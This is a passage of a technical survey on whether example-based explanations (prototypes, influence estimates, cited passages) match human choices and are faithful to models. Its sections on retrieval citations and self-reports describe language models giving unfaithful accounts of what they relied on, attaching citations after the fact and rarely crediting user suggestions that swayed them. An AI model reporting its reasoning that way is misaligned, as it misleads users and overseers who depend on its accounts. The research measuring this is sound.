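HIVE's main task, finding the correct prediction among four, was harder because it gave participants no scores to add up. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% by guessing. Both figures cover only photographs the models classified correctly. For GradCAM, Kim and colleagues also tested wrong predictions, and participants' success fell from 71.2% when the model was right to 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

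They did include wrong predictions for all four methods when participants saw one explanation at a time. The table adds the other three methods to the ProtoPNet figures given earlier.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
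| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

With every method, people believed most of the wrong predictions. Someone who trusts everything would score 100% in the other two columns, so the last column is more informative. By that measure, ProtoPNet's prototypes helped people more than the other explanations did, while ProtoTree's hardly helped at all. ProtoTree's participants understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly.

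In another version of this task, Kim and colleagues added three example photographs of the predicted species to each GradCAM heat map. Belief in correct predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, but belief in wrong ones fell only from 67.2% to 63.2%. The extra confidence came from the photographs, which the network did not use in computing its predictions.

### Heart recordings and medical students

A later study, *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, May 2026), found much higher acceptance. It adapted Davoodi and colleagues' questions to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and compared two models whose prototypes are one-second stretches of real recordings.

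The first model, ProtoSSL, learns 1,000 prototypes from about eight million recordings without using any diagnoses. It is trained to recognise when two recordings come from the same patient. It then assigns to each diagnosis the prototypes that respond most differently to recordings with and without that diagnosis. The final step ties each prototype to a real example, as in ProtoPNet. The second model learned its prototypes from labelled recordings.

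The judges were seven final-year medical students from one US medical school, all trained to read electrocardiograms. They saw 20 recordings, five for each of four diagnoses, and both models had diagnosed all 20 correctly. For each model, the students said whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, and then whether it convincingly matched the new recording. They didn't know which model was which.

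| | ProtoSSL | Label-trained model | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype accepted | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Match accepted | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 points (5.0 to 25.0) |

The label-trained model was still the better predictor. Given one recording with a diagnosis and one without, it ranked them correctly 90.0% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for ProtoSSL. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate diagnoses, even when those patterns aren't clear examples of any diagnosis. This fits what Davoodi and colleagues saw with TesNet. But ProtoSSL had learned from eight million more recordings, and that alone may have given it better examples. A third model, which learned from the same recordings with labels, could have separated the two explanations, but the students didn't rate it.

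Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the smallest this test can give with seven people (2 × (1/2)⁷). It means that all seven students accepted more of ProtoSSL's cases, and it would have been the same whether the gap was 5 points or 50. The intervals reflect only the differences between students. Neither they nor the p-value account for the choice of recordings, so another 20 recordings might well produce a different gap.

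The students also often disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29. Given how often they said yes, this means that two students gave the same answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 65% by chance. When they compared the two matches directly, they preferred ProtoSSL's 45.7% of the time and the other model's 25.7%, and otherwise chose "Both" or "Neither". Counting those ties as half gives ProtoSSL a modest advantage, with a preference rate of 60%.

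The acceptance rates probably overstate how convincing the cases would be in a hospital. The researchers chose recordings with one dominant abnormality and excluded wrong diagnoses, and they acknowledge that excluding wrong diagnoses may inflate the results. They told the students to judge the shape of the heartbeat and not the model's similarity score, but the display included the score, and a high number is hard to ignore. Song and colleagues add that students may prefer textbook examples, while more experienced doctors may not. The study also had no random recordings with the correct diagnosis as a control.

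### Precedents that judges cited

Judges' citations are a more direct test because the judges chose the cases themselves. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) trained language models on 8,344 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict, from the facts of a case, which Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court would find breached. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each training case affected the prediction for each of 913 new cases, and compared these estimates with the precedents the court cited.

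They counted precedents in two ways. *Cited* precedents are earlier cases the judges named in their reasoning. *Claimed* precedents are all earlier cases in which someone claimed a breach of the same Articles, because in their view any of these could bind the court. They also separated *applied* precedents, which had the same outcome as the new case, from *distinguished* ones, which had a different outcome.

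The highest rank correlation was 0.180, for claimed precedents in which the court had found a breach and did so again. For cited precedents of the same kind, it was only 0.013. Neither number supports the conclusion that the models have some grasp of the relevant law but ignore the cases that judges consider important.

No judge selected the claimed precedents, so the larger number isn't a comparison with anyone's choices. An earlier case about the same Article with the same outcome has the label the model needs to predict, so we would expect it to influence the prediction whether or not the model reasons like a judge.

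The smaller number is low largely because citations are rare. Pairing 913 new cases with 8,344 earlier ones gives 7.6 million pairs, and only 2,012 of them are cited precedents of this kind. As in the earlier example of a doctor who marks three X-rays out of 1,000, a rank correlation can't be high when almost every item is tied. If q is the share of pairs that are precedents, the highest possible Spearman correlation is approximately

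maximum = √(3q(1 − q))

The maximum possible result is 0.028 for the cited precedents and 0.48 for the 643,377 claimed ones, so the actual results are 46% and 37% of their maximums. This means a cited precedent had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen other pair about 73% of the time, and a claimed precedent about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' influential cases therefore match the judges' citations at least as well as they match the broader group of claimed precedents.

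A figure of 73% is still too low to be useful, because it means that about a quarter of the other cases score higher than a typical cited precedent. In an archive of 8,344 cases, a lawyer would have to read more than 2,000 others before reaching it.

Valvoda and Cotterell also conclude that the models struggle with distinguished precedents, because the correlations were close to zero or negative, from −0.026 to 0.020. But judges cite a distinguished precedent to explain why the new case should come out differently. If a model treated such a case as evidence for the opposite outcome, the case's influence would be negative, so a negative correlation could mean that the model uses the case roughly as a judge does.

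Better prediction didn't bring closer agreement between model and human choices. The researchers measured prediction with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed breaches and false alarms. They used two language models, BERT and LEGAL-BERT (which was trained on legal texts), and two designs. The simple design predicts only whether there was a breach, while the joint design also distinguishes failed claims from Articles that nobody raised.

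| Model | F1 | Correlation with all precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 |

The best predictor agreed less with the precedents than the worst one did. This doesn't show that prediction and agreement are unrelated, because there were only four models, their F1 scores were very similar, and within each design LEGAL-BERT did at least as well on both measures. All four models are also very small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

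The researchers considered whether the models might be relying on cases that support their own wrong predictions. When they looked only at correct predictions, the best correlation with all precedents rose from 0.157 to 0.183. They then redefined the precedents to fit whatever outcome the model had predicted, which should have raised the correlation again if the models were using cases that supported their own answers. Instead, the highest value in their results table was 0.032. (The paper's text gives 0.011, which is the table's figure for a different model.) The researchers take this low correlation as further evidence that the models don't reason from precedent. But their influence score measures a case's effect on the loss for the *true* outcome, so when the model is wrong, a case that pushed it towards its wrong answer counts as harmful. This may explain part of the fall, and researchers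 could check by calculating influence on the predicted outcome.

### Could errors in the influence estimates explain the low figures?

They could explain a good part of them. If the errors are random, they weaken the correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × correlation between estimated and actual influence

Basu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.97 between estimated and actual influence, but on networks far smaller than BERT. If the estimates for the legal models correlated with actual influence at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.36 with claimed precedents would appear as 0.18. If they correlated at 0.37, even a true correlation of 0.48, the highest possible, would appear as 0.18. We don't know how closely the estimates for the legal models track actual influence, but retraining a model without each of a few dozen cases in turn would give a rough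 idea.

The errors could also differ between the two designs. If so, the joint models' lower correlations might only mean that influence functions work less well on them, and the comparison between prediction and agreement would also be unreliable.

However, accurate estimates might not raise the figures much. Barshan and colleagues showed that plain influence tends to pick the same few strange cases repeatedly, and judges have no reason to cite those. Valvoda and Cotterell also ranked all 7.6 million pairs together. A new case that is difficult for the model may have large influence scores for every earlier case, and these fill both ends of the ranking regardless of what the judges cited. Ranking the earlier cases separately for each new case would avoid this without requiring new estimates.

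### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

The 2022 result of 0.06 and the 2026 result of 82.9% measure different things, so they do not show that agreement has risen.

| Result | What it measures | Expected by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (ProtoTree in HIVE) | Correlation of scores with ratings | 0 | Unknown, as people's own consistency is unknown |
| 43% (TesNet) | Share of matches that online workers accepted | Unknown | 100% |
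| 98% (ProtoPNet in "Guess who?") | Share of categories that people named correctly | 10% | 100% |
| 82.9% (ProtoSSL) | Share of matches that medical students accepted | Unknown | 100% |
| 0.013 (cited precedents) | Rank correlation with judges' citations | 0 | 0.028 |

Even the two acceptance rates aren't comparable, although Song and colleagues based their questions on Davoodi and colleagues' design. One-second segments of heartbeats from patients with the same condition look much alike, while a photograph of a bird contains different things that can be confused, such as a head, a wing and a branch. The medical students also saw only correct predictions and knew which diagnosis the case was supposed to support.

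Accepting a case is also a much weaker form of agreement than choosing it. If an archive contains fifty recordings that would each convince a student, she will accept whichever one the model shows her. But if she and the model each picked one of the fifty at random, they would pick the same one only 2% of the time. Of these participants, only the judges could pick a different case from the archive, so we don't know how often the others would have picked the model's.

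The studies agree that we can't infer from a model's accuracy whether people will like its cases. Davoodi and colleagues saw this with TesNet's seven prototypes, Song and colleagues with the label-trained heart model, and Valvoda and Cotterell with the joint legal models. The first comparison is an informal observation, the second involves a difference in training data, and the third relies on uncertain influence estimates. Because these flaws are so different, it is unlikely that all three results are mistaken.

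## Testing whether an accepted case did the work in the model

The medical students who accepted most of ProtoSSL's matches were judging recordings, so they would have given the same answers if the model had reached its diagnoses in some other way. Whether people accept a case is separate from whether the model used it, so there are four combinations: accepted and used, accepted but not used, rejected but used, and rejected and not used.

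| People | Model | Example | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Used it | The stored X-ray supplied much of the score, and the doctor sees the same cloudy patch in it | The explanation may be both convincing and faithful, but the doctor and the model may have matched different features |
| Accept it | Didn't use it | A second network, trained on human judgements, picked the X-ray after the model had produced the label | The doctor learns what pneumonia looks like but nothing about the model |
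| Reject it | Used it | The stored X-ray came from the same machine, whose traces made the two images similar to the model | The model relies on something irrelevant, or in other cases on a real sign that the doctor missed |
| Reject it | Didn't use it | A faulty influence estimate returned an X-ray that had hardly affected the output | The explanation method failed, and the model may be fine |

When people accept a case that the model didn't use, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the kind that worried Jacovi and Goldberg most. A doctor may ask what went wrong after seeing an absurd X-ray, but has no reason to look further after seeing a sensible one. In a study that measured only acceptance, the sensible X-ray would score higher even if the absurd one had produced the label.

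### Why agreement can't show that an explanation is faithful

High agreement that a case justifies a label is not enough to make the case a faithful explanation of how the model produced the label. Suppose a hospital's screen shows the label "pneumonia" beside X-ray A, and nine in ten doctors accept A as a justification. An engineer then replaces the model with one that computes the same label from the patient's age and temperature, but leaves the screen unchanged. Nine in ten doctors still accept A because they see the same screen, although A now plays no part in producing the label.

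Suppose the model and the screen stay the same, but the hospital asks students instead of specialists. The specialists recognised a faint sign in A that the students can't see. Agreement drops, but the explanation is as faithful as before because the model's computation hasn't changed. High agreement is therefore not necessary for faithfulness either.

Agreement between an influence estimate and a person's choice can still be weak evidence that the estimate works. Suppose researchers think an estimate is equally likely to work on their model or to return noise. A doctor picks the best of five X-rays with the same label, so noise would match her choice 20% of the time. A working estimate might match it 60% of the time if the model relies on much the same signs as doctors do. A match would then raise the probability that the estimate works from 50% to 75%.

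This calculation can easily fail. If the model relies on traces of the X-ray machine, even a perfect estimate might match the doctor only 20% of the time, and the researchers would learn nothing from a match. If they chose the estimate because doctors liked its cases, it might match 60% of the time whether or not it is accurate. So agreement is evidence for the estimate only if nobody chose it for its appeal and experiments on the model separately suggest that the model relies on the same signs as people.

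### Removing a reference case

The simplest experiment is a *deletion test*, in which researchers remove a reference case and check whether the output changes. In the earlier ten-case example, cases A to E gave the predicted label 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0 points, and F to J together gave a rival label 7.0 points. The model's top three cases were A, B and C, while a person chose A, B and D.

| Cases removed | Score of predicted label | Score of rival | Output |
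|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 7.0 | Predicted label |
| A | 6.0 | 7.0 | Flips to rival |
| B | 7.5 | 7.0 | Predicted label |
| D | 9.0 | 7.0 | Predicted label |
| B and D | 6.5 | 7.0 | Flips to rival |

The person was right about A, since the model would have given a different answer without it. The person also accepted D, but removing D alone doesn't change the answer. D still supplied a tenth of the winning score, and removing both B and D does change the answer. A researcher who removed only one case at a time would wrongly conclude that B and D together made no difference.

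It is therefore better to report the change in the score as well as any change in the label, and to compare the score change with the effect of removing a random case with the same label. Here, removing a random case lowers the predicted label's score by 2.0 points on average. Removing A lowers it by 4.0 points and removing D by 1.0.

Researchers also need to define what removing a case means. If the model adds up a contribution from each case, they can drop that case's term. In a nearest-neighbour vote, the next nearest case replaces the one removed. Suppose seven neighbours vote four to three and we remove one of the four. If the eighth-nearest case has the same label as the removed case, the vote is still four to three, and the removed case seems to have had no effect. If it has the other label, the output flips. The test result therefore depends on the eighth-nearest case, which had no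 vote in the original decision.

For a model with prototypes, the equivalent test is *prototype ablation*, which sets one prototype's contribution to zero. In the earlier sparrow example, ablating the clay-colored sparrow's head prototype would cut that species' lead over each rival by 3.954 + 1.977, or 5.931, at ProtoPNet's starting weights. Covering the bird's head in the photograph is a different test, because ProtoPNet uses each prototype's highest score among 49 patches. With the head covered, the prototype's score would come from the next-best patch and may be well above zero.

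When researchers remove a prototype from PRISM, the language model with a residual, they have to keep the residual fixed. If the model recomputes it, the residual absorbs the prototype's contribution and the output stays exactly the same, however important the prototype was.

None of these tests shows whether the model learned from a case. Researchers can only check that directly by retraining the model without it. Retraining can easily disagree with the other tests, because a mislabelled X-ray may have shaped the model's representation without being displayed, and a displayed X-ray may have had little effect on training. Retraining is also noisy. If a score varies by 0.5 between runs on the same data, a change of 0.3 after removing a case is not evidence that the case had an effect.

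### Changing one feature of the input

Deleting A can show that it mattered, but not which similarity to the new X-ray made it matter. Suppose the doctor and the model both choose A. Researchers make two copies of the new X-ray, one without the cloudy patch and one without the letter that a technician placed in the corner. When the patch is missing, the doctor switches to another case, but A's contribution only falls from 4.0 to 3.7. When the letter is missing, the doctor still chooses A, but A's contribution falls to 0.8. If nothing else changes, the predicted label now has 6.8 points and loses to the rival's 7.0. The doctor and the model chose the same case, but the doctor relied on the patch and the model relied mostly on the letter.

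The compression experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues was a real test of this kind, because they changed almost nothing about the bird photographs except the traces of compression. Two of their checks make the result more convincing. The model's accuracy also fell on the uncompressed photographs, so the traces affected its decisions as well as the displayed similarity scores. Those scores didn't all shrink in proportion, as they would have if the model had just become less sensitive overall.

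The compression was heavy, at a quality setting of 20%, and milder compression might matter less. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that typical noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have similar effects, but didn't test this. They found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. They describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

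Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that editing an input may make it unlike those the model normally receives, or remove useful context. For example, no real patient's X-ray has a grey square over one lung, so the model may be reacting to the square. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere is a useful control. Deleting a stored case largely avoids the problem of unusual inputs, because an archive with one X-ray fewer is still an ordinary archive.

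### The comparison is visible but the representation isn't

A built-in explanation shows which items the model compared and how much each comparison counted. It doesn't show what the numbers in the representation stand for, so the user has to guess from the pictures, which may have little to do with those numbers. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a recent relative of ProtoPNet, with parts of car photographs. The altered model still classified bird species with 85% accuracy.

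They did this by changing the projection step, which ties each prototype to a real photograph. They first assigned car photographs to bird species at random and projected the prototypes onto those, which worked less well. They then matched each prototype with the parts of car photographs whose representations were closest to it. A car part could evidently replace part of a bird if its representation, a list of numbers, was close enough, because the rest of the calculation uses only those numbers.

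The car prototypes are faithful in the sense that their representations enter the sum, and removing them would change the scores. But nobody would choose a car to justify classifying a bird. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable, and that people overlook this because they tend to see the resemblance they expect.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the model and set out to make its prototypes uninformative, so we can't infer from their result how often ordinary training produces matches this strange. A viewer would also notice a whole car immediately. But they point out that the swap might be hard to spot on a screen that shows only small patches. A curved, shiny edge could belong to a beak or a bumper. The experiment does show that even when a prototype has the correct label and contributes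 to the prediction, its picture may not show what the model responded to.

### Citations that the model may not have used

The clearest examples of acceptable evidence that a model didn't use come from language models that cite documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search engine finds passages related to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them with citations. The passages don't have to come from the training data, but readers treat them much as the doctor treats the X-ray on her screen.

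In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped to cause the statement. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that says so, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. A reader who checks the citation will be satisfied because it is correct, but it is not faithful.

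They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They gave it five Wikipedia passages with each question. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again. A phrase on its own doesn't support an answer, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it.

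The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers that repeated the planted phrase. Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but they measured how often one model cited a passage containing a planted phrase. The share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be quite different.

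*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without any planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, citing a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave essentially the same answer but now cited the television episode, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

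This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of the cited sentences in two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% in a third Wikipedia set, and 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. The lower rates don't show that citations have improved since 2024, because Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and counted every answer, whether or not it repeated the phrase.

Their control also showed that counting every citation of a passage can be misleading. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage afterwards in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because the researchers had picked the passage for being cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the rate was 10.6% to 19.7%. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for passages of this kind may be too high for a similar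 reason.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might just be following instructions when it cites the planted words, since they are in the passage. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies. But the model had given the answer before anyone planted the words, so it didn't need them. At the very least, the reader can't tell from the citation which passage the answer depends on.

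They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. No agent did clearly better than the original model in any of the twelve comparisons. The only statistically significant difference was on the web questions, where one agent did 3.0 percentage points worse. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the rewards didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

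### Training a model to report what it used

Taking information away is a more direct test than planting words. Zhou, Sang and colleagues did this in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), mainly with answers that a user had suggested. They ran each question once with the suggestion and four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or if the model hadn't followed the suggestion in the first place. They left out the cases in between.

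Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on. The researchers scored these lines as follows:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential information credited + share of non-influential information not credited) / 2

A model that always or never credits the user scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference.

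Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on their own answers, rewriting only the last line of each answer to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning didn't have this effect. One such model reached 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in the line that users see.

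Cases where the answer agrees with the suggestion are the most informative, because the reader can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion. On these cases, one of the trained models improved from 0.49 to 0.77. It also improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages written to argue for a wrong answer, although its training had used only simpler passages. But when the training covered only users' suggestions, the model's score for information from software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

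These results show that developers can train a model to report dependence more accurately, but the reports still aren't reliable enough to replace the test, since the trained model was wrong about one answer in six. Zhou and colleagues point out that removal misses information that only reinforces an answer. In the ten-case example, D would count as non-influential even though it added a point. A user who reads that the answer relied on nothing may conclude that the passage had no effect, which the test can't establish.

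### Do people prefer less faithful explanations?

Some evidence suggests that explanations people find natural are less faithful. Most of it concerns highlighted text, where an explanation marks the words that mattered to a prediction. Researchers commonly score such explanations in two ways:

comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score without the marked words

sufficiency = score for the full text − score with only the marked words

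A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the marked words lowers the model's score for its prediction. It also has *low* sufficiency, because the score stays high when the model sees only those words.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared three kinds of highlights on two language models. The models checked facts and decided whether one sentence follows from another. The highlights marked single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases, such as a phrase in a claim and the matching phrase in the evidence. The researchers gave each kind the same number of words so that longer phrases had no automatic advantage.

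Single words did best on comprehensiveness, while pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency and were closer to what human annotators had marked. Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and plausibility. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure faithfulness, and the highlights closer to people's choices did worse on only one of them, so the study doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful explanations in general. People may mark enough words to justify an answer and stop, while a model also uses clues elsewhere in the text.

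Evidence on the other side comes from Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, who changed the language model instead of the highlighting method. An ordinary network adds constants at many steps, and these belong to no particular word. Wang and colleagues removed them, so that the words' contributions add up to the whole score. They also changed how each unit responds to its input x:

output = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

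Here ŵ is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input aligns with it. With B = 1.5, the setting in the main tests, the extra factor is the square root of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.81 gives a factor of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.04 gives 0.2. The factor therefore shrinks the unit's output much more when the input matches the weights poorly, and training favours weights that align with patterns useful for the task.

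On three tasks, these built-in highlights had comprehensiveness scores of 64, 75 and 60 with a model based on BERT, while the best after-the-fact methods on an ordinary BERT model reached 52, 58 and 45. Accuracy was about the same on two tasks and 4.2 percentage points lower on the third. Five annotators also rated explanations of 50 texts from 1 to 5, and gave the B-cos highlights significantly higher ratings than three after-the-fact methods, both for how well they understood the explanations and how much they agreed with them.

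This is good evidence that faithfulness and human approval can improve together, but the human study was small. The annotators, students of computer science or computational linguistics, rated explanations only for texts that both models labelled the same way. A biased model can also produce sensible-looking highlights. At B = 2.5, the model labelled 73.5% of texts containing the word "black" as hate speech, compared with 52.9% for the ordinary model and 49.0% in the actual data.

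The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Sun and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the explanation, so an explanation that looked more human could easily leave out what the model used. Wang and colleagues trained a model to rely on fewer, more relevant words, so a faithful explanation could also look sensible. The same should hold for reference cases. If a model groups X-rays by machine, its faithful cases will look odd, and choosing better-looking ones will hide the problem without fixing it.

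### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Another approach is to call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. An observer saw a question and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

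gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and moral dilemmas, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

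Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

The observers in this study were language models, so we don't know whether people would have learned as much from the explanations. But researchers could easily adapt the test to reference cases. They would show doctors an X-ray, its label and the cases behind it, then ask what label the model would give a similar X-ray. If these doctors predict no better than doctors who saw no cases, they haven't learned from the cases how the model behaves, even if they like the cases.

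By this standard, the car prototypes fail completely. The model does compare birds with cars, but a person who sees a bumper beside a wing can't predict what the model will do next. A person can also predict a model's labels well while being wrong about how it works. If a hospital uses portable machines mainly for its sickest patients, an observer who believes the model relies on signs of a portable machine might predict its labels well, even if it actually responds to cloudy patches. Only X-rays in which one appears without the other, such as healthy lungs imaged on a portable machine, would reveal the mistake.

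### When the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) showed that such conflicts are not just measurement errors. It compared comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, which checks whether an explanation's numbers predict how the score will change. For any two of the three, the paper constructs a model and a pair of explanations that the two criteria rank in opposite orders.

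In the ten-case sum, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't conflict if we measure both by the predicted label's lead. Removing a list of cases lowers the lead by their total contribution, and keeping only those cases leaves a lead equal to that total. The total is 8.0 for the model's list of A, B and C and 7.5 for the person's list of A, B and D, so the person's list is nearly as good by both measures.

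Tests of whether a case is necessary and whether it is sufficient can disagree when cases interact. Suppose a model uses only the closest case for each label, and its archive contains two nearly identical X-rays. Removing one changes almost nothing because the model uses the other instead, so neither is necessary, yet either one alone is enough to produce the label.

Shanklin and colleagues describe the reverse situation in lending. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. A common attribution method, based on Shapley values, splits the joint effect into 2 points for credit history and 2 for credit use. A notice with room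 for two reasons therefore lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use is wrong, the applicant has no reason to check it based on the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" means "accurate about the model", and that an explanation can only be accurate if it makes a definite claim. A list of factors leaves open whether the model needed them, whether they were enough, and how much each one added. They argue that researchers should decide which of these claims to make based on what the explanation is for. They developed the argument for highlighted inputs and a fixed model, so it doesn't cover retraining, but the same ambiguity affects reference cases.

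In her thesis, Sun trained language models to score better on one test of whether their written reasoning was faithful, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to other tests. A developer who reports a single faithfulness score may therefore have improved only that score.

A hospital that shows a doctor X-ray A should decide what it is claiming about A. If the claim is that the label would have been different without A, a deletion test can check it. If the claim is that the model learned to recognise pneumonia partly from A, testing it requires retraining the model without A. If the claim is that A and the new X-ray share a sign of disease, the hospital needs to edit that sign out of the image and see whether the similarity disappears. The doctor will probably assume this last claim, but neither her approval of A nor a successful deletion test supports it.

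## Selecting or training for cases that people accept

Suppose the hospital finds that its model does use the X-rays on the screen, but that doctors would rarely choose them. The hospital can keep the model and display other X-rays that doctors find more convincing, or it can retrain the model so that X-rays that look alike to doctors are also close together in the representation. Changing the display is easy and doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Retraining is harder and could make the predictions worse, but only retraining can bring the cases the model uses closer to the ones doctors would pick.

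Greater accuracy alone probably won't make a model's cases more acceptable to people. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), larger models, longer training and stronger regularization usually raised accuracy but consistently lowered agreement with human perception. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no correlation between interpretability and performance. Models that more closely matched people's broad judgements of similarity did tend to be easier to interpret, which is a reason to try training for such a match, although the sample was small.

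### Justification and persuasion

Liu and colleagues count a displayed case as persuasion rather than justification if it comes from a different representation than the label does. They therefore try to train a single representation that separates the classes and matches people's sense of similarity.

A system can also persuade with cases from the right representation by choosing which ones to show together. Liu and colleagues compare two displays. The *neutral* display shows the nearest case from each class without the model's label. The *persuasive* display shows the nearest case from the predicted class beside the *furthest* case from the other class, which makes the prediction look obvious. They use the persuasive display only to evaluate representations and advise against using it in practice.

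The displayed case and the label can depend on different features even when both come from the same representation. Suppose a representation has two numbers. The classifier uses only the first, which separates pneumonia from healthy lungs, and the second tracks something people notice, such as the patient's build. The new X-ray is at (9, 2), and two stored pneumonia X-rays are at (9, 6) and (7, 2). The system displays the one at (7, 2) because it is 2 units away instead of 4, and people like it because the builds match. But the other X-ray matches the new one exactly on the only number that affects the label. Training can produce accurate labels and cases people accept in this way, so a hospital has to check whether the displayed cases are similar on the features that affect the label.

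### Training on people's judgements of similarity

Liu and colleagues start with a standard image network and train it on labelled images and triplet judgements together. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = λ · classification loss + (1 − λ) · triplet loss

triplet loss = Σ max( d(r, c) − d(r, o) + 1, 0 )

Here r is the reference image, c is the candidate the person chose, o is the other candidate, and d is the distance in the representation. If the chosen X-ray is 3 units from the reference and the other is 5 units away, then 3 − 5 + 1 = −1, which counts as a loss of 0, so the triplet has no effect on training. If the distances are 3 and 3.4, the chosen X-ray is closer, but by less than the required 1 unit, so the loss is 0.6. If they are 5 and 3, the loss is 3, and training moves the chosen X-ray closer to the reference and the other farther away.

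The weight λ sets the balance between classification and similarity. At 1 the model is an ordinary classifier, and at 0 it models only similarity and can't assign labels. Liu and colleagues mostly used 0.5, but the exact value hardly mattered in their simulation. With λ at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the distances matched about 97% of the judgements, compared with 67% for the ordinary classifier, and classification accuracy stayed above 99%. Real people give noisier answers, so the choice of λ will probably matter more outside the simulation.

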